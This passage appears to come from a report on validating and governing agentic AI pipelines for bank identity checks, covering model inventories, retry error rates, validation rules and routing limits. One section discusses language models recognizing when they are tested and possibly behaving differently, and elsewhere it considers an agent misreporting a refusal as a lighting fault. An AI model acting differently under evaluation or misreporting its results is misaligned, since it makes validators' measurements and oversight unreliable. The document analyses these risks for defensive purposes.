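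With one entry per agent, the bank would have five entries, each recording what the agent may do and who is responsible for it. This would help an investigator find out which agent ordered a retry, but the entries would not show how the agents interact. Suppose an impostor's video gets a low score on a busy evening. The recovery agent treats the score as a failure and orders a retry, the selector picks the fast model because the queue is long, and the escalation agent lets the case through because the fast model returned a confident pass. The impostor gets an account even though every agent behaved as its entry describes. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, warned in a June 2026 consultation report that several agents may interact in unanticipated ways even without colluding.

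A single entry for the whole configuration would catch this case, because the bank would test the pipeline as applicants use it, including retries. Rearranging the same agents may also change their decisions, which is another reason to list the arrangement itself. But if the false acceptance rate doubled, the bank could not tell from this entry which part to repair. The entry would also not show that the password team depends on the same face match.

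The configuration also changes often. If the bank edits a prompt or threshold once a week and creates an entry for each edit, it will have 52 nearly identical entries after a year. The bank can use the 2011 rule to decide when to create an entry. A change that warrants new validation gets a new entry, and a smaller one gets only a new version number.

The bank should probably keep all three kinds of entry, 14 in total, and link them. It would approve the configuration as a whole and use the other entries to trace problems and assign responsibility. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box* proposes something similar. It calls inventories with one model per entry "obsolete" and recommends organizing the list by use case, with links between the agents, models, tools and permissions involved in each. The links are the valuable part of the proposal. IBM has consulting work to sell here, though,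 and "obsolete" goes too far because the bank still needs the component entries.

### Weaknesses that entries share

Aggregate risk, which the 2026 text describes in nearly the same words as the 2011 text, can go unnoticed even when all 14 entries are good. One obvious source is the video that the liveness check and face match share. To find less obvious overlaps, the bank needs a searchable record of where each model's training data came from and which base model (a general-purpose model that a bank or supplier adapts to a particular job) it uses.

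Suppose the recovery, selection and escalation agents all run on the same language model, which too often attributes low scores to bad lighting. The recovery agent orders a retry, the selection agent chooses the model for poor light, and the escalation agent flags nothing unusual. All three decisions reflect the same error, so the bank should not count these agents as checks on one another. If every inventory entry names the base model, the bank can find this shared dependence with a search that takes seconds.

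Shared base models are likely to be common. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of industry respondents use internal workflows built on external base models, and that OpenAI was the most-used provider. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals which dependency creates the most systemic risk for their AI operations. About 21% chose "model monoculture", another 21% chose the lack of an exit strategy, and 37% chose dependence on external data. The shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to pick one, and many who chose another answer may also worry about monoculture.

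One bank's inventory can't show which models other banks use. A fraudster who learns to fool a supplier's liveness model can try the same method at every bank that uses it. Only the supplier or a supervisor could know which banks those are.

### Registers of agents at banks

There appears to be no published count of how many banks keep a register of their AI agents, and survey estimates of how many use agents vary widely. KPMG's *Quarterly AI Pulse Survey* (2026) found that 39% of banks had deployed agents. The survey ran from April 28 to May 25 and covered 204 US business leaders at organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, presumably only some of them bankers. Capgemini surveyed 1,100 executives at financial institutions and interviewed 40. According to Banking Dive, three in five banks in that survey use agentic AI for loan processing and customer onboarding. The two surveys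 had different respondents and questions, but the lack of an agreed definition of an agent probably adds to the gap. Without a shared definition, two departments in the same bank could also use different rules to fill in one register.

Nearly half of the banks and insurers in Capgemini's survey are creating jobs for people who supervise agents. These supervisors will need to know which agents exist and who owns them, and some banks may not be able to tell them. *Why Banks Must Validate the Identity of AI Agents*, by SouthState Correspondent, the SouthState division that serves other banks, reports that the division has seen bank agents "without traceable ownership and without consistent activity logging". It gives no number, so this is anecdotal evidence, though from a business that deals with many banks.

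JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the FSB, is the most detailed account from a large bank. The bank suggests that firms may give each agent its own identifier and record who invoked, approved, configured or supervised it. It says every agentic system should have a named human owner, and each agent should have only the access it needs. It also recommends that firms consider the outside services an agent depends on, such as model providers, tool connectors and data sources. The bank is still building the framework it describes, and says that many such practices "remain nascent" across the industry. It also advises against treating agents as "synthetic employees". That seems right for a model inventory, because an employee record assumes one stable individual, whereas a bank can run a hundred copies of an agent and change its prompt on the same day.

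*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" records for agents that make payments. Each record would list the agent's operator, software version and account permissions, the services it may contact, its escalation rules and how to revoke its authority. SouthState Correspondent suggests a registry that regulators and counterparties could query, like the one for companies' legal entity identifiers. Such a registry makes sense for an agent that deals with strangers on a customer's behalf. The invented bank's selector operates only within the bank's own systems, so an internal register is enough.

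Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises financial institutions to consider maintaining a centralized AI inventory. It discusses the FSB's June draft, and a Bank of Japan notice announced the final report in October. The draft also describes "shadow AI", tools that employees adopt without authorization. An inventory alone can't solve this problem, because employees have no reason to report those tools.

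### A sample entry for the model selector

The table shows a possible entry for the bank's model selector, assuming the selector is a language model. All the details, including the bank, are invented. Most of the table consists of fields from the 2011 guidance, and the added fields draw partly on the proposals above.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose a liveness or document model for each attempt on a consumer checking account application | 2011 guidance |
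| Usage | 10,000 applications and at least 20,000 choices a day | 2011 guidance |
| Restrictions | No business accounts; never the fast liveness model on dim video | 2011 guidance |
| Inputs | Image-quality grades, queue length, names of models already tried | 2011 guidance |
| Underlying components | Supplier's language model, with exact version; links to the entries for five liveness and document models | 2011 guidance |
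| Output and use | The name of one model, which the pipeline then runs | 2011 guidance |
| Status | Working; last updated October 12; no policy exceptions | 2011 guidance |
| Responsible people | Owner in online account opening; lead developer; validator from another department | 2011 guidance |
| Validation | Completed October 30; next planned for April | 2011 guidance |
| Expected validity | Six months, or until an event reopens approval | 2011 guidance, adapted |
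| Tools | Image-quality service, queue monitor, routing service | Added |
| Permissions | May read technical data about the images; may not change thresholds or pass an applicant | Added |
| Prompt version | Version number and a copy of the exact text | Added |
| Permitted routes | Those that the validation covered, as listed in the configuration entry | Added |
| Events that reopen approval | New language model version; edited prompt; new tool; new or replaced liveness or document model; traffic to any model outside the tested range | Added |
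| Revocation | Operations staff can replace the selector with a fixed rule | Added |

The selector receives a list of the models the pipeline has already tried but, by design, not their scores. If it also received the scores, and its developers judged it by how many applicants completed the process, they might end up with a selector that sends rejected applicants to the most lenient model. A validator who reads only the selector's purpose and output would have no reason to check for this, so the inputs are worth listing too.

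The prompt needs its own field because a small edit can have a large effect. If a developer changes "prefer accuracy" to "prefer speed when the queue is long", thousands of applicants may get a different model, even though the program's code and the liveness models haven't changed.

The agencies' field for expected validity suits a model that goes out of date gradually, but the selector can go out of date suddenly, when its supplier releases a new version or a colleague replaces a liveness model. The list of events therefore matters more than the six-month limit, which remains as a backstop for changes not on the list.

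The selector's risk is harder to rate. IBM Promontory proposes that banks rank agents by autonomy, permissions and role, and it considers agents that coordinate others riskier because their failures spread. The selector's permissions are fairly low-risk, since it can't move money or open an account, but it influences every application. For identity checks, its role should probably count for more than its permissions, and the bank should place it in a high tier.

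### How an inventory goes stale

Kubam says engineers can update each component independently and swap in new models without downtime, and presents this as an advantage. It helps with fraud detection, because a bank can respond to a new kind of deepfake within hours. But when a bank has to take a system offline to change it, people schedule the work, tell other departments and fill in forms, and somebody would update the inventory along the way. Changing models without downtime removes that occasion.

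Suppose the invented bank's engineers replace version 4 of the fast liveness model with version 5. They move some traffic to the new version, check for errors, then move the rest and shut down the old version, all without applicants noticing. The inventory still lists version 4 with its validation date, and the selector's entry still refers to a validation that used version 4, so both entries are wrong within hours. If version 5 is faster but weaker on dim video, the selector will keep choosing it based on how version 4 performed.

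While both versions are running, the bank in effect has four liveness models and 1,176 possible routes. Two records that name the "fast model" may refer to different versions of the software, even if they are for two attempts by the same applicant.

The 2011 guidance relies on a model's owner to report changes to it promptly, and on internal auditors to catch what owners miss. Both are probably too slow for a pipeline that changes every week. A bank could instead connect the inventory to its deployment software, which would block any version of a component or prompt that has no approved entry. Engineers would need a way to bypass the block in an emergency, and the software could then create a temporary entry with an expiry date. Auditors could test the arrangement by comparing the versions logged for a few hundred past applications with the inventory as it stood on the day of each application.

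This would not help with changes that a supplier makes on its own servers. The FSB notes that suppliers may change the models behind their AI systems without adequate notice, and that reverting to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible. At the invented bank, the selector's entry could still show the right product name, prompt and validation date after the supplier had changed the language model that the validators tested.

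## Independent validation, and what retries do to error rates

The invented bank's inventory lists October 30 as the date its model selector was last validated. Under the 2011 approach, people with no stake in the selector should have examined its design, tried to make it fail and compared its choices with known results. Banks have years of practice validating single models, but a pipeline that gives rejected applicants another try is harder to validate. Retries can nearly triple the share of impostors who get through, even if every model performs exactly as its validators found.

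### Who does the testing

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators who generally neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. The purpose of this independence is to give validators a reason to look for faults, and the agencies cared more about what validators find and what the bank then changes than about reporting lines. Developers may run some tests themselves, as long as an independent person critically reviews that work and does additional testing.

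This arrangement suits agents because the engineers who built the pipeline already have the software to run thousands of stored applications through it. A validator from another department can let them run the tests but should choose the cases, because the engineers may unintentionally pick kinds of forgeries that the pipeline already catches. An AI tool can also help write test cases, but it may miss the same problems as the agents if it runs on the same base model.

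If validators find significant deficiencies in a model, SR 11-7 says the bank should not use it, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the bank fixes the deficiencies.

The Federal Reserve and OCC, joined by the FDIC, loosened several of these expectations in April 2026.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Validators generally neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Reviewers need enough independence to stay objective; rigor matters more than organizational structure |
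| Timing | Before first use, in proportion to the risk; if a lack of data prevents this, the bank documents the gap and adds other controls | "Generally" before first use; an urgent business need may justify starting earlier, with limits or closer monitoring |
| Conceptual soundness | Review theory, assumptions and data, and compare alternatives | Similar, but interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for some models |
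| Sensitivity analysis | Where appropriate, vary inputs slightly, alone and together | Not mentioned |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare outputs with actual outcomes; tests on held-out data do not replace back-testing | Same comparison, with back-testing as one of several possible forms |
| Repeat review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |

The exception for urgent business needs probably matters most for identity checks. If fraudsters start using a new deepfake tool on Monday and a bank has a better detector by Tuesday, the bank has good reason not to wait six weeks for a full validation. But a team under pressure to open more accounts can call almost anything urgent, so a bank that borrows this exception should let someone outside that team decide when it applies.

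### Testing a classifier and testing an agent

To evaluate conceptual soundness, a validator asks whether a model's design makes sense for its job. For the liveness classifier, this means reading the published research on the method and checking whether the training videos resemble those the bank's applicants send, including videos taken on old phones in bad light. A validator can do much less of this for an agent built on a language model. No established theory explains why a model trained to predict text should be good at deciding who gets another attempt, and the supplier is unlikely to share its training data.

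A validator can still examine what the bank built around the language model, including the information the agent receives and the actions it can take. The validator can also check whether the job needs a language model. In their 2011 guidance, the agencies wanted banks to compare a model with alternatives. The obvious alternative to the selector is a line of code that sends dim video to the model for poor light. If that line does as well as the agent on the same cases, the bank should use it because it is far easier to test.

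Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs slightly and checking that the output moves no more than expected. A validator can darken a video by 5%, compress it a little more, and then do both at once, since combinations may reveal problems that single changes do not. The classifier's score should change only gradually. An agent chooses between separate actions, such as "escalate" and "retry", so validators have to decide before the test which changes should alter its choice. Reordering the facts in the case description should not alter it, and neither should changing the surname. An agent that escalates some surnames more often could expose the bank to claims of discrimination.

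Validators must also run each case many times, because a language model's output may vary between runs. If an agent escalates a suspicious case in 93 of 100 runs and orders a retry in the other 7, the validation report should give both numbers.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened. For a liveness classifier, testers film real people and make fakes, so they know the right answer for every video. Judging a retry requires knowing whether the applicant was genuine and what the bank would have done without the retry. Validators can take past applications whose outcomes the bank has since learned and run them through the pipeline twice, once with the agent and once with a fixed rule. In 2011 the agencies recommended a similar parallel test for revised models. This test leaves out most refused applicants, because a bank rarely learns whether they were fraudsters.

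### How retries change the error rates

Suppose validators have found that a liveness model passes an impostor's video with probability p = 1% and rejects a genuine one with probability q = 5%. If the bank allows n attempts and accepts anyone who passes at least one, it stops an impostor only when all n fail. If the attempts are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n, so the false acceptance rate over n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A genuine applicant is rejected only after failing all n attempts, which has probability q^n.

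The table applies these formulas to the liveness step at the invented bank, assuming that 100 of its 10,000 daily applications are fraudulent.

| Attempts allowed | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Impostors passed per day | Genuine applicants refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 1 | 495 |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.25% | 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.0125% | 3 | 1 |

On these figures, allowing three attempts instead of one lets in about two more impostors a day and keeps about 494 more honest customers. The bank benefits unless an impostor costs it more than about 250 times as much as a lost customer, so a product team would understandably ask for retries.

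Real attempts are rarely independent, however. If the recovery agent sends the same video to the same model, it will normally get the same score. The attempts are then fully correlated, so three attempts still pass 1% of impostors and reject 5% of genuine applicants.

Most retries fall somewhere between these extremes, and the correlation may differ between honest applicants and fraudsters. If 4% of genuine applicants have phones so poor that they fail every time, and the rest fail about 1% of the time, three attempts lower the false rejection rate only from 5% to 4%. Fraudsters who make a new deepfake for each attempt may get nearly the full benefit of three independent tries. The bank would then let in almost three times as many impostors as it would with one attempt, and still turn away 396 honest people a day. A validation report based on single attempts would not show this, so the bank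 would have to give the same test applicants all three attempts and count the final errors.

Switching models between attempts can raise the error rate further. If the three liveness models pass 0.5%, 2% and 3% of impostors, and an impostor who keeps failing gets to try all three, the combined rate is between 3% and 5.5%, however correlated the models' errors are. It can't be lower than the most lenient model's rate, because anyone who would fool that model either gets in earlier or eventually reaches it. The 0.5% model therefore gives the bank very little protection against persistent fraudsters.

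Even the upper figure assumes that impostors do not get better with each attempt. A fraudster who learns from each refusal, and whose chance of passing rises from 1% to 2% to 4% over three attempts, gets in 6.9% of the time.

### Breakdowns, bad pictures and refusals

A retry after a breakdown has none of these effects, because the liveness model has not yet scored the applicant. The false acceptance rate stays at 1% no matter how often the server fails.

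Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the identity proofing standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish several kinds of failure, including technical failures (such as an unavailable service), user errors (such as a blurred picture of a license) and process failures (such as an applicant who lacks the required document). A low liveness score fits none of these. When an automated check such as a face comparison fails, they suggest offering the applicant a "trusted referee", a trained person who handles exceptions.

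Dim and blurred videos are the difficult cases. If a quality check rejects a dim video before the liveness model scores it, the next video still counts as the applicant's first attempt. But if the model gives the video a low score and the agent then blames the lighting and requests another, the new video is a retry after a refusal. The agent should therefore decide whether a video is usable before it can see a score.

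A fraudster who can make a check end in a technical failure instead of a refusal can try as many times as he likes. Validators can test for this with deliberately darkened impostor videos. They should also check what happens when an applicant closes the app just before the result arrives.

### Attempts and transactions

Biometric testers have dealt with repeated attempts for decades. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) distinguishes the error rate of a single comparison from that of a transaction, which may include several attempts. If a system allows three attempts, a transaction counts as a false acceptance if an impostor matches on any attempt, and as a false rejection only if a genuine user fails all three. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), also lists separate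 measures for one-to-one comparisons and complete verification systems.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies identity verification products, applies the ISO vocabulary to selfies. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) defines an attempt as one selfie and a transaction as one or more attempts used to decide whether the applicant is the person on the document. The false acceptance rate is a share of transactions.

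A bank can easily miss the difference in its own logs. In the independent case above, about 3 of every 100 impostors get in, and the 100 make about 297 attempts because nearly all of them use all three. A dashboard that divides passes by attempts shows 1%. It would also show 1% if the bank allowed ten attempts, although 9.6% of impostors would then get in. Mansfield and Wayman recommend averaging over users instead, because averaging over attempts gives too much weight to people who need several.

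The FIDO definitions need some adapting to fit agents. If the selector sends one selfie to a second model, the applicant has made one attempt in FIDO's sense but has had two chances to pass. A bank should therefore count by application and include every rerun. It also has to decide whether a refused applicant who starts again the next morning is continuing the same transaction. For measuring fraud, it should probably treat the restart as part of the same transaction.

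Mansfield and Wayman normally use "impostor attempt" to mean that someone presents his own face without trying to imitate the victim, and deliberate attacks are outside the scope of the ISO/IEC standard. A face matcher that confuses two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons may still accept a large share of deepfakes, so validators need to test for deepfakes separately.

### How many tests a route needs

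Validators need many tests to show that a route rarely passes impostors. Mansfield and Wayman describe the "Rule of 3": if n independent tests produce no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests would be (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To show a false acceptance rate below 0.1%, a bank needs about 3,000 fraudulent test applications on a route, with none accepted. If one is accepted, the bank needs about 4,700 in total.

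Testing all 546 routes this way would take 1.6 million tests. A more realistic plan is to run 3,000 fraudulent applications through the pipeline and let the agents route them, which measures the configuration as a whole. Validators can then force another 3,000 down each of the few routes that look most dangerous, such as those that end with the most lenient model after two refusals. Allowing fewer attempts would also reduce the number of tests needed.

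The same 3,000 tests are more informative when errors are common. At a true error rate of 1%, they should produce about 30 errors. Under a companion rule that Mansfield and Wayman take from earlier work, 30 errors are enough for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed rate, which here means between 0.7% and 1.3%.

Mansfield and Wayman warn that both rules are too optimistic because they assume independent tests. Ten samples from each of 100 people provide less evidence than one from each of 1,000. Similarly, 3,000 deepfakes from one generator provide less evidence than 3,000 from many, since a detector that misses one may miss most of the others. The FIDO Alliance measures how often attacks succeed for each method of producing them. A bank should do the same, or good results against printed photographs may hide bad ones against deepfakes.

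According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*, a FIDO certificate for face verification is based on at least 10,000 test verifications, so tests in the thousands are normal in this industry. But the certificate covers only a supplier's product. If a bank puts a selector in front of three certified products, the combined system is not certified.

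### What NIST asks for

Temoshok and colleagues wrote their guidelines mainly for federal agencies, but banks may adopt them voluntarily. The guidelines set numerical limits on error rates, which the identification rule for banks does not. The table shows these limits and what each rate would become if a bank allowed three independent attempts and accepted a pass on any of them.

| Error | NIST limit | After three attempts at the limit |
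|---|---|---|
| Face match accepts a stranger | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Face match rejects the right person | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Face check accepts an impostor's spoof | Under 7% | Just under 19.6% |
| Document check accepts a forgery | 10% | 27.1% |
| Document check rejects a genuine document | 10% | 0.1% |

NIST's limits on spoofs and forgeries are loose enough that retries matter a great deal. A fraudster with a deepfake and a forged license has to beat both checks. If the two checks only just meet the limits and work independently, about 0.7% of such fraudsters succeed with one attempt at each check and about 5.3% with three attempts at each, even though both checks comply in either case.

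The guidelines require periodic testing of the biometric algorithms by independent bodies, and an assessment in conditions substantially similar to actual use. No demographic group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate, so a face match that rejects 0.6% of genuine applicants overall may reject at most 0.75% in any group. The groups to consider include those defined by sex, age and skin tone, where these affect performance. The service must use one fixed threshold for everyone.

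A model selector can create a larger gap than this even if no single model does. Suppose the bank applies the 25% limit to its liveness checks. The fast model rejects 1% of genuine applicants and the model for poor light rejects 3%, each at the same rate for every skin tone. But the image-quality software tends to mark pictures of darker-skinned people as dim, so the selector sends 50% of them to the model for poor light, compared with 10% of everyone else. If they make up a fifth of applicants, the bank rejects 2% of them and 1.36% of applicants overall. Their rejection rate is 47% higher than the overall rate, although each liveness model would pass a demographic test by itself.

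Checking the demographic limit also takes larger samples than the rule of 30 errors suggests. Testers who know a group's error rate only to within 30% can't tell whether it is 25% higher than another group's. Measuring the rate to within 10% takes about 270 errors per group, or 27,000 genuine applicants at an error rate of 1%.

### Kubam's results as a validator would read them

Kubam tested a pipeline much like the invented bank's on fairly large data sets: 20,000 genuine selfies, 10,000 spoofs such as printed photos and replayed videos, 5,000 deepfakes, 50,000 real ID cards and 10,000 synthetic or forged ones. The paper doesn't say where the images came from or describe any split between training and test data, which a validator would ask about first. Both matter because a detector usually does better on fakes from generators it has trained on.

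The deepfake detector caught 91.3% of deepfakes, compared with 77.5% for the baseline. Its miss rate of 8.7% is above NIST's 7% limit, although that limit applies to the whole face check and not to one detector. With three independent attempts, an attacker would have a 23.9% chance of getting at least one deepfake past this detector.

Kubam also reports a precision of 89.7%, meaning that share of the detector's alarms were for actual deepfakes. Precision depends on how common deepfakes are in the data. If the test used the deepfakes and the genuine selfies, one video in five was a deepfake, and the detector raised a false alarm on about 2.6% of genuine selfies. At that rate, the invented bank would get about 260 false alarms a day. Even if all 100 of its daily fraudsters used deepfakes and the detector caught about 91 of them, its precision would be 26%.

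Five in six of Kubam's test documents were genuine, so a program that called every document genuine would score 83.3%. Kubam's baseline, which only matches templates, scored 84.3%. The full pipeline's 96.1% is a real improvement, but on 60,000 documents it means 2,340 errors, and Kubam does not report how many of them were forgeries that passed. If all of them were, the pipeline accepted 23.4% of forgeries, and if none were, it accepted no forgeries and rejected 4.7% of genuine documents. NIST's 10% limit for accepted forgeries lies between these extremes, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the pipeline meets it.

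Service failures fell from 12% to 7.8%, which Kubam credits to the agents. The drop is not evidence about fraud, and it is modest for automatic retries. If every failed call got one retry and failures were independent, the rate would fall from 12% to 1.4%. Most failed calls therefore either got no retry or failed again.

None of the tests isolates the effect of the agents. Kubam compares an older pipeline with a new one that differs in its services, scaling and agents. Kubam credits the escalation agent with 15% better recall of anomalies, for example, but reports no run with that agent switched off. Kubam also doesn't explain how the accuracy figures treat cases that go to human reviewers. If the figures exclude those cases, the pipeline could raise its score by escalating the hard ones.

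A validator would ask for three runs of the pipeline on the same data: one with single attempts, one with a fixed rule that retries only breakdowns, and one with the agents. Comparing the false acceptance rate per application across the runs would show what the agents add.

### Agents that recognize a test

Tests before launch are useful only if the system behaves the same way after launch. A liveness classifier normally gives a video the same score whether it comes from a tester or an applicant. A language model also processes the context, so it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

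Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked them which were which. They report each model's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could also separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models.

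A model that can recognize a test when asked does not necessarily act on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models change their behavior little after remarking that they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. There seems to be no published case of an identity-checking agent that behaved better in validation than in use.

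A bank should still take the possibility seriously, because a carelessly built validation set contains many signs that it is a test. An agent could notice an applicant called "Test User 0412", an empty queue at midday, or a batch in which a sixth of the licenses are forged, as in Kubam's data. If the agent became more cautious as a result, it would escalate more cases, and the bank would measure a false acceptance rate lower than the rate in production.

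The agent's written reasoning offers a partial check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentioned being tested during safety tests and in real traffic. It reports similar levels in both, except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It also cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. If a bank's agents mentioned tests more often during validation than in real use, that would be a warning sign, but finding no difference would prove little.

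Removing the clues is a better approach, though it requires many more test cases. Validators can replay past applications in their original order and at their original pace, with realistic names and queues and only a few known frauds among many genuine cases. If one application in 100 is fraudulent, the 3,000 fraudulent tests that the Rule of 3 calls for require 300,000 applications, which is a month of normal traffic at the invented bank. The bank can also limit the clues by giving its agents less to read. Its selector has few clues because it never sees an applicant's details, while a recovery agent that reads a full description of each case has many more.

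## Limits on use, and agents that choose their own route

Suppose validators find that the invented bank's fast liveness model is weak on dim video. The bank can repair the model, withdraw it, or limit it to bright video. Limiting the model is usually the cheapest choice, but it protects the bank only if the model selector, which decides when the model runs in this pipeline, enforces the limit.

### Limits in the two versions of the guidance

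In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC treated limits on a model's use as a way to manage the risk that remains after validation. They said that if testing showed a model was unreliable in some conditions, management should consider modifying it, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach.

Control staff, who oversee the risks that business units take with models, should have the authority to restrict a model's use and should monitor the limits. They may temporarily excuse a model from the usual validation procedures, but the exception has to be subject to some control, such as a deadline for finishing the validation. Internal auditors evaluate how the bank sets and monitors its limits. They also test whether models with gaps in their validation are under suitable controls.

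The agencies did not define the "very tight constraints" under which a model with significant deficiencies may run. For identity checks, a good constraint is to let a new model refuse applicants but not pass them. For example, a bank could use a deepfake detector that it has only partly validated to screen applicants whom the existing checks have already passed. Even an inaccurate detector can't raise the false acceptance rate when used this way. It may refuse many genuine customers, so the bank should also limit how many people it can refuse in a day.

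In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC mention limits on use only once, as an example of a control for a model that a bank needs before validation is complete. They write that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and that sound practice then involves considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls. They no longer mention the audit of limits or control staff's authority to restrict models, so the withdrawn text is again the better template.

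Both versions assume that a person decides to use a model for a new purpose, and that this person can read the restriction in the inventory, ask for an exception and be held accountable for ignoring the restriction. None of this happens when the selector makes the decision, which it does at least 20,000 times a day.

IBM Promontory considers wrong actions, rather than wrong output, the distinctive risk of agents. A forbidden retry fits this description. But an agent that chooses its own route can also do harm through how often it makes certain choices, even when each one looks reasonable.

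### How rerouting changes the error rate

Suppose the bank's accurate liveness model passes 0.5% of impostors and its fast model passes 4%. Each applicant gets one attempt, and for now the bank doesn't use the model for poor light. If a share *s* of fraudulent applications goes to the fast model, the overall false acceptance rate is 0.5% × (1 − *s*) + 4% × *s*.

When 10% of fraudulent applications go to the fast model, 0.85% of all fraudulent applications pass the liveness check. When 60% go to it, 2.6% pass. At 100 fraudulent applications a day, the number of impostors who pass in a 30-day month rises from about 26 to about 78. Neither model has changed, so a validator who retested each one would get the same results as before. The agencies wrote in 2011 that banks should redevelop a model whose results consistently fall outside the acceptable range, but redeveloping either of these models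 would not address the cause, which is the change in routing.

Several things can shift the mix, including load and image quality. If the selector sends 60% of applications to the fast model during busy hours and 10% at other times, and a quarter of the day's impostors arrive during busy hours, the rate for the whole day is about 1.3%. If an update loosens the image-quality service's grading, the service will grade some dim videos as clear, and the selector will send them to the fast model while still following its rules. The 4% figure may then be too low, because the fast model is weaker on dim video.

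Fraudsters' adaptation is harder to notice. If they repeat whatever worked last time, more of their applications will reach the model that passes more of them, even if they don't know the bank has two models. Suppose the fast model keeps handling 10% of genuine applications while its share of fraudulent ones rises from 10% to 60%. Its daily traffic grows only from 1,000 applications to 1,050. A cap on its total traffic would catch a shift caused by load but would miss this one, so the bank needs monitoring to detect it.

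If the bank will tolerate a false acceptance rate of 1%, no more than about one in seven fraudulent applications may go to the fast model. The bank can't enforce that limit directly, because it doesn't know which applications are fraudulent. It can only make sure that every route open to a fraudster keeps the rate at or below 1% on its own.

One way is to raise the fast model's threshold until it passes only 0.3% of impostors, and to send everyone it doesn't pass to the accurate model. An impostor then gets two chances, but at most 0.8% of impostors pass overall, however they behave, as long as both models perform as they did in testing. The fast model can still clear the easy cases, but more genuine applicants have to wait for the slower model.

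### Instructions and fixed code

The bank could write its limits into the agents' instructions, for example by adding "never use the fast model on dim video" to the selector's prompt. This is quick, and a language model will usually comply. But if it fails to comply in one choice out of 1,000, the selector will break a rule about 20 times a day.

A safer arrangement is to put a small fixed program, called the dispatcher, between the agents and the models. When an agent asks to run a model, the dispatcher checks the request against a list of rules and either runs the model or refuses. Fixed code can also contain mistakes, but it repeats them under the same conditions, so testers have a good chance of finding them. The liveness and document models would have to ignore every order on the agents' shared event bus that did not come from the dispatcher, or an agent could bypass it.

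Part of this arrangement exists in commercial designs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published a reference design with IBM for KYC checks, in which services outside the agents manage retries and control which agent may use which tool. But a supervisor agent still draws up its own plan for each case. The system approves the customer automatically if the agents' confidence is above 95%, orders additional verification if it is between 75% and 95%, and sends the case to a person if it is below 75%. AWS doesn't say how many additional checks a customer may have, so a bank that adopted the design would need to set its own limit.

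The table lists six limits for the invented bank, all of which belong in fixed code. The agents' instructions can repeat them so that the agents waste less time on requests the dispatcher will refuse.

| Limit | Where the bank enforces it | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted routes | Dispatcher | Longer queues at busy times | A wrong image grade puts an applicant on the wrong route |
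| Retry caps by cause | Dispatcher | More genuine applicants refused | A service reports a refusal as a breakdown |
| Fixed thresholds | Settings that agents can't edit | The bank can't quickly loosen a check that refuses too many people | A new model version scores on a different scale |
| Separate permissions to recommend and to approve | Access rights and a fixed approval program | Milliseconds for a program, perhaps hours for a person | The approval program relies on an agent's summary |
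| Time limit | Dispatcher | Some slow but genuine applications go on hold | The selector picks the fast model to finish in time |
| Safe default when a service fails | Dispatcher | Applicants wait during an outage | The backlog arrives all at once |

### Permitted routes and retry caps

The invented bank could permit four liveness sequences: the accurate model alone, the model for poor light alone, the fast model alone if it passes the applicant at its stricter threshold, and the fast model followed by the accurate one if it doesn't. For documents, it could permit the slower model alone, or the quick model followed by the slower one, with a pass required from both so that the second model adds protection rather than giving the applicant another chance.

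This leaves eight routes instead of 546, not counting reruns after a breakdown. Testing each with 3,000 fraudulent applications would take 24,000 tests instead of 1.6 million, so the bank could realistically validate every route it uses.

Limiting the selector causes delays on busy evenings. If 1,500 people apply in an hour and the accurate model can handle 1,200, 300 will still be waiting when the hour ends, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. A selector without limits would clear the queue by lowering the standard of the check. The better remedy is more computing capacity, which Kubam's design adds automatically when demand rises.

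Retry caps should depend on the cause of the failure. The bank might allow three reruns after a breakdown and five new recordings when a quality check rejects the video before scoring. After a refusal, it might allow only the attempts in the permitted route. The dispatcher should take the cause from the service that failed, not from the recovery agent, which might misreport a low score as a lighting problem. It should also count attempts by applicant, so that closing the app and starting again doesn't reset the count.

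A strict cap on retries after refusals turns away honest applicants. At a 5% rejection rate, allowing one attempt instead of three turns away 494 more of them a day if attempts are independent, but only 99 more if most of the people the bank refuses have phones that fail every time. A bank should measure how often the same applicants fail repeatedly before it sets the cap, and could send some of those it would turn away to a human reviewer.

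### Thresholds and permissions

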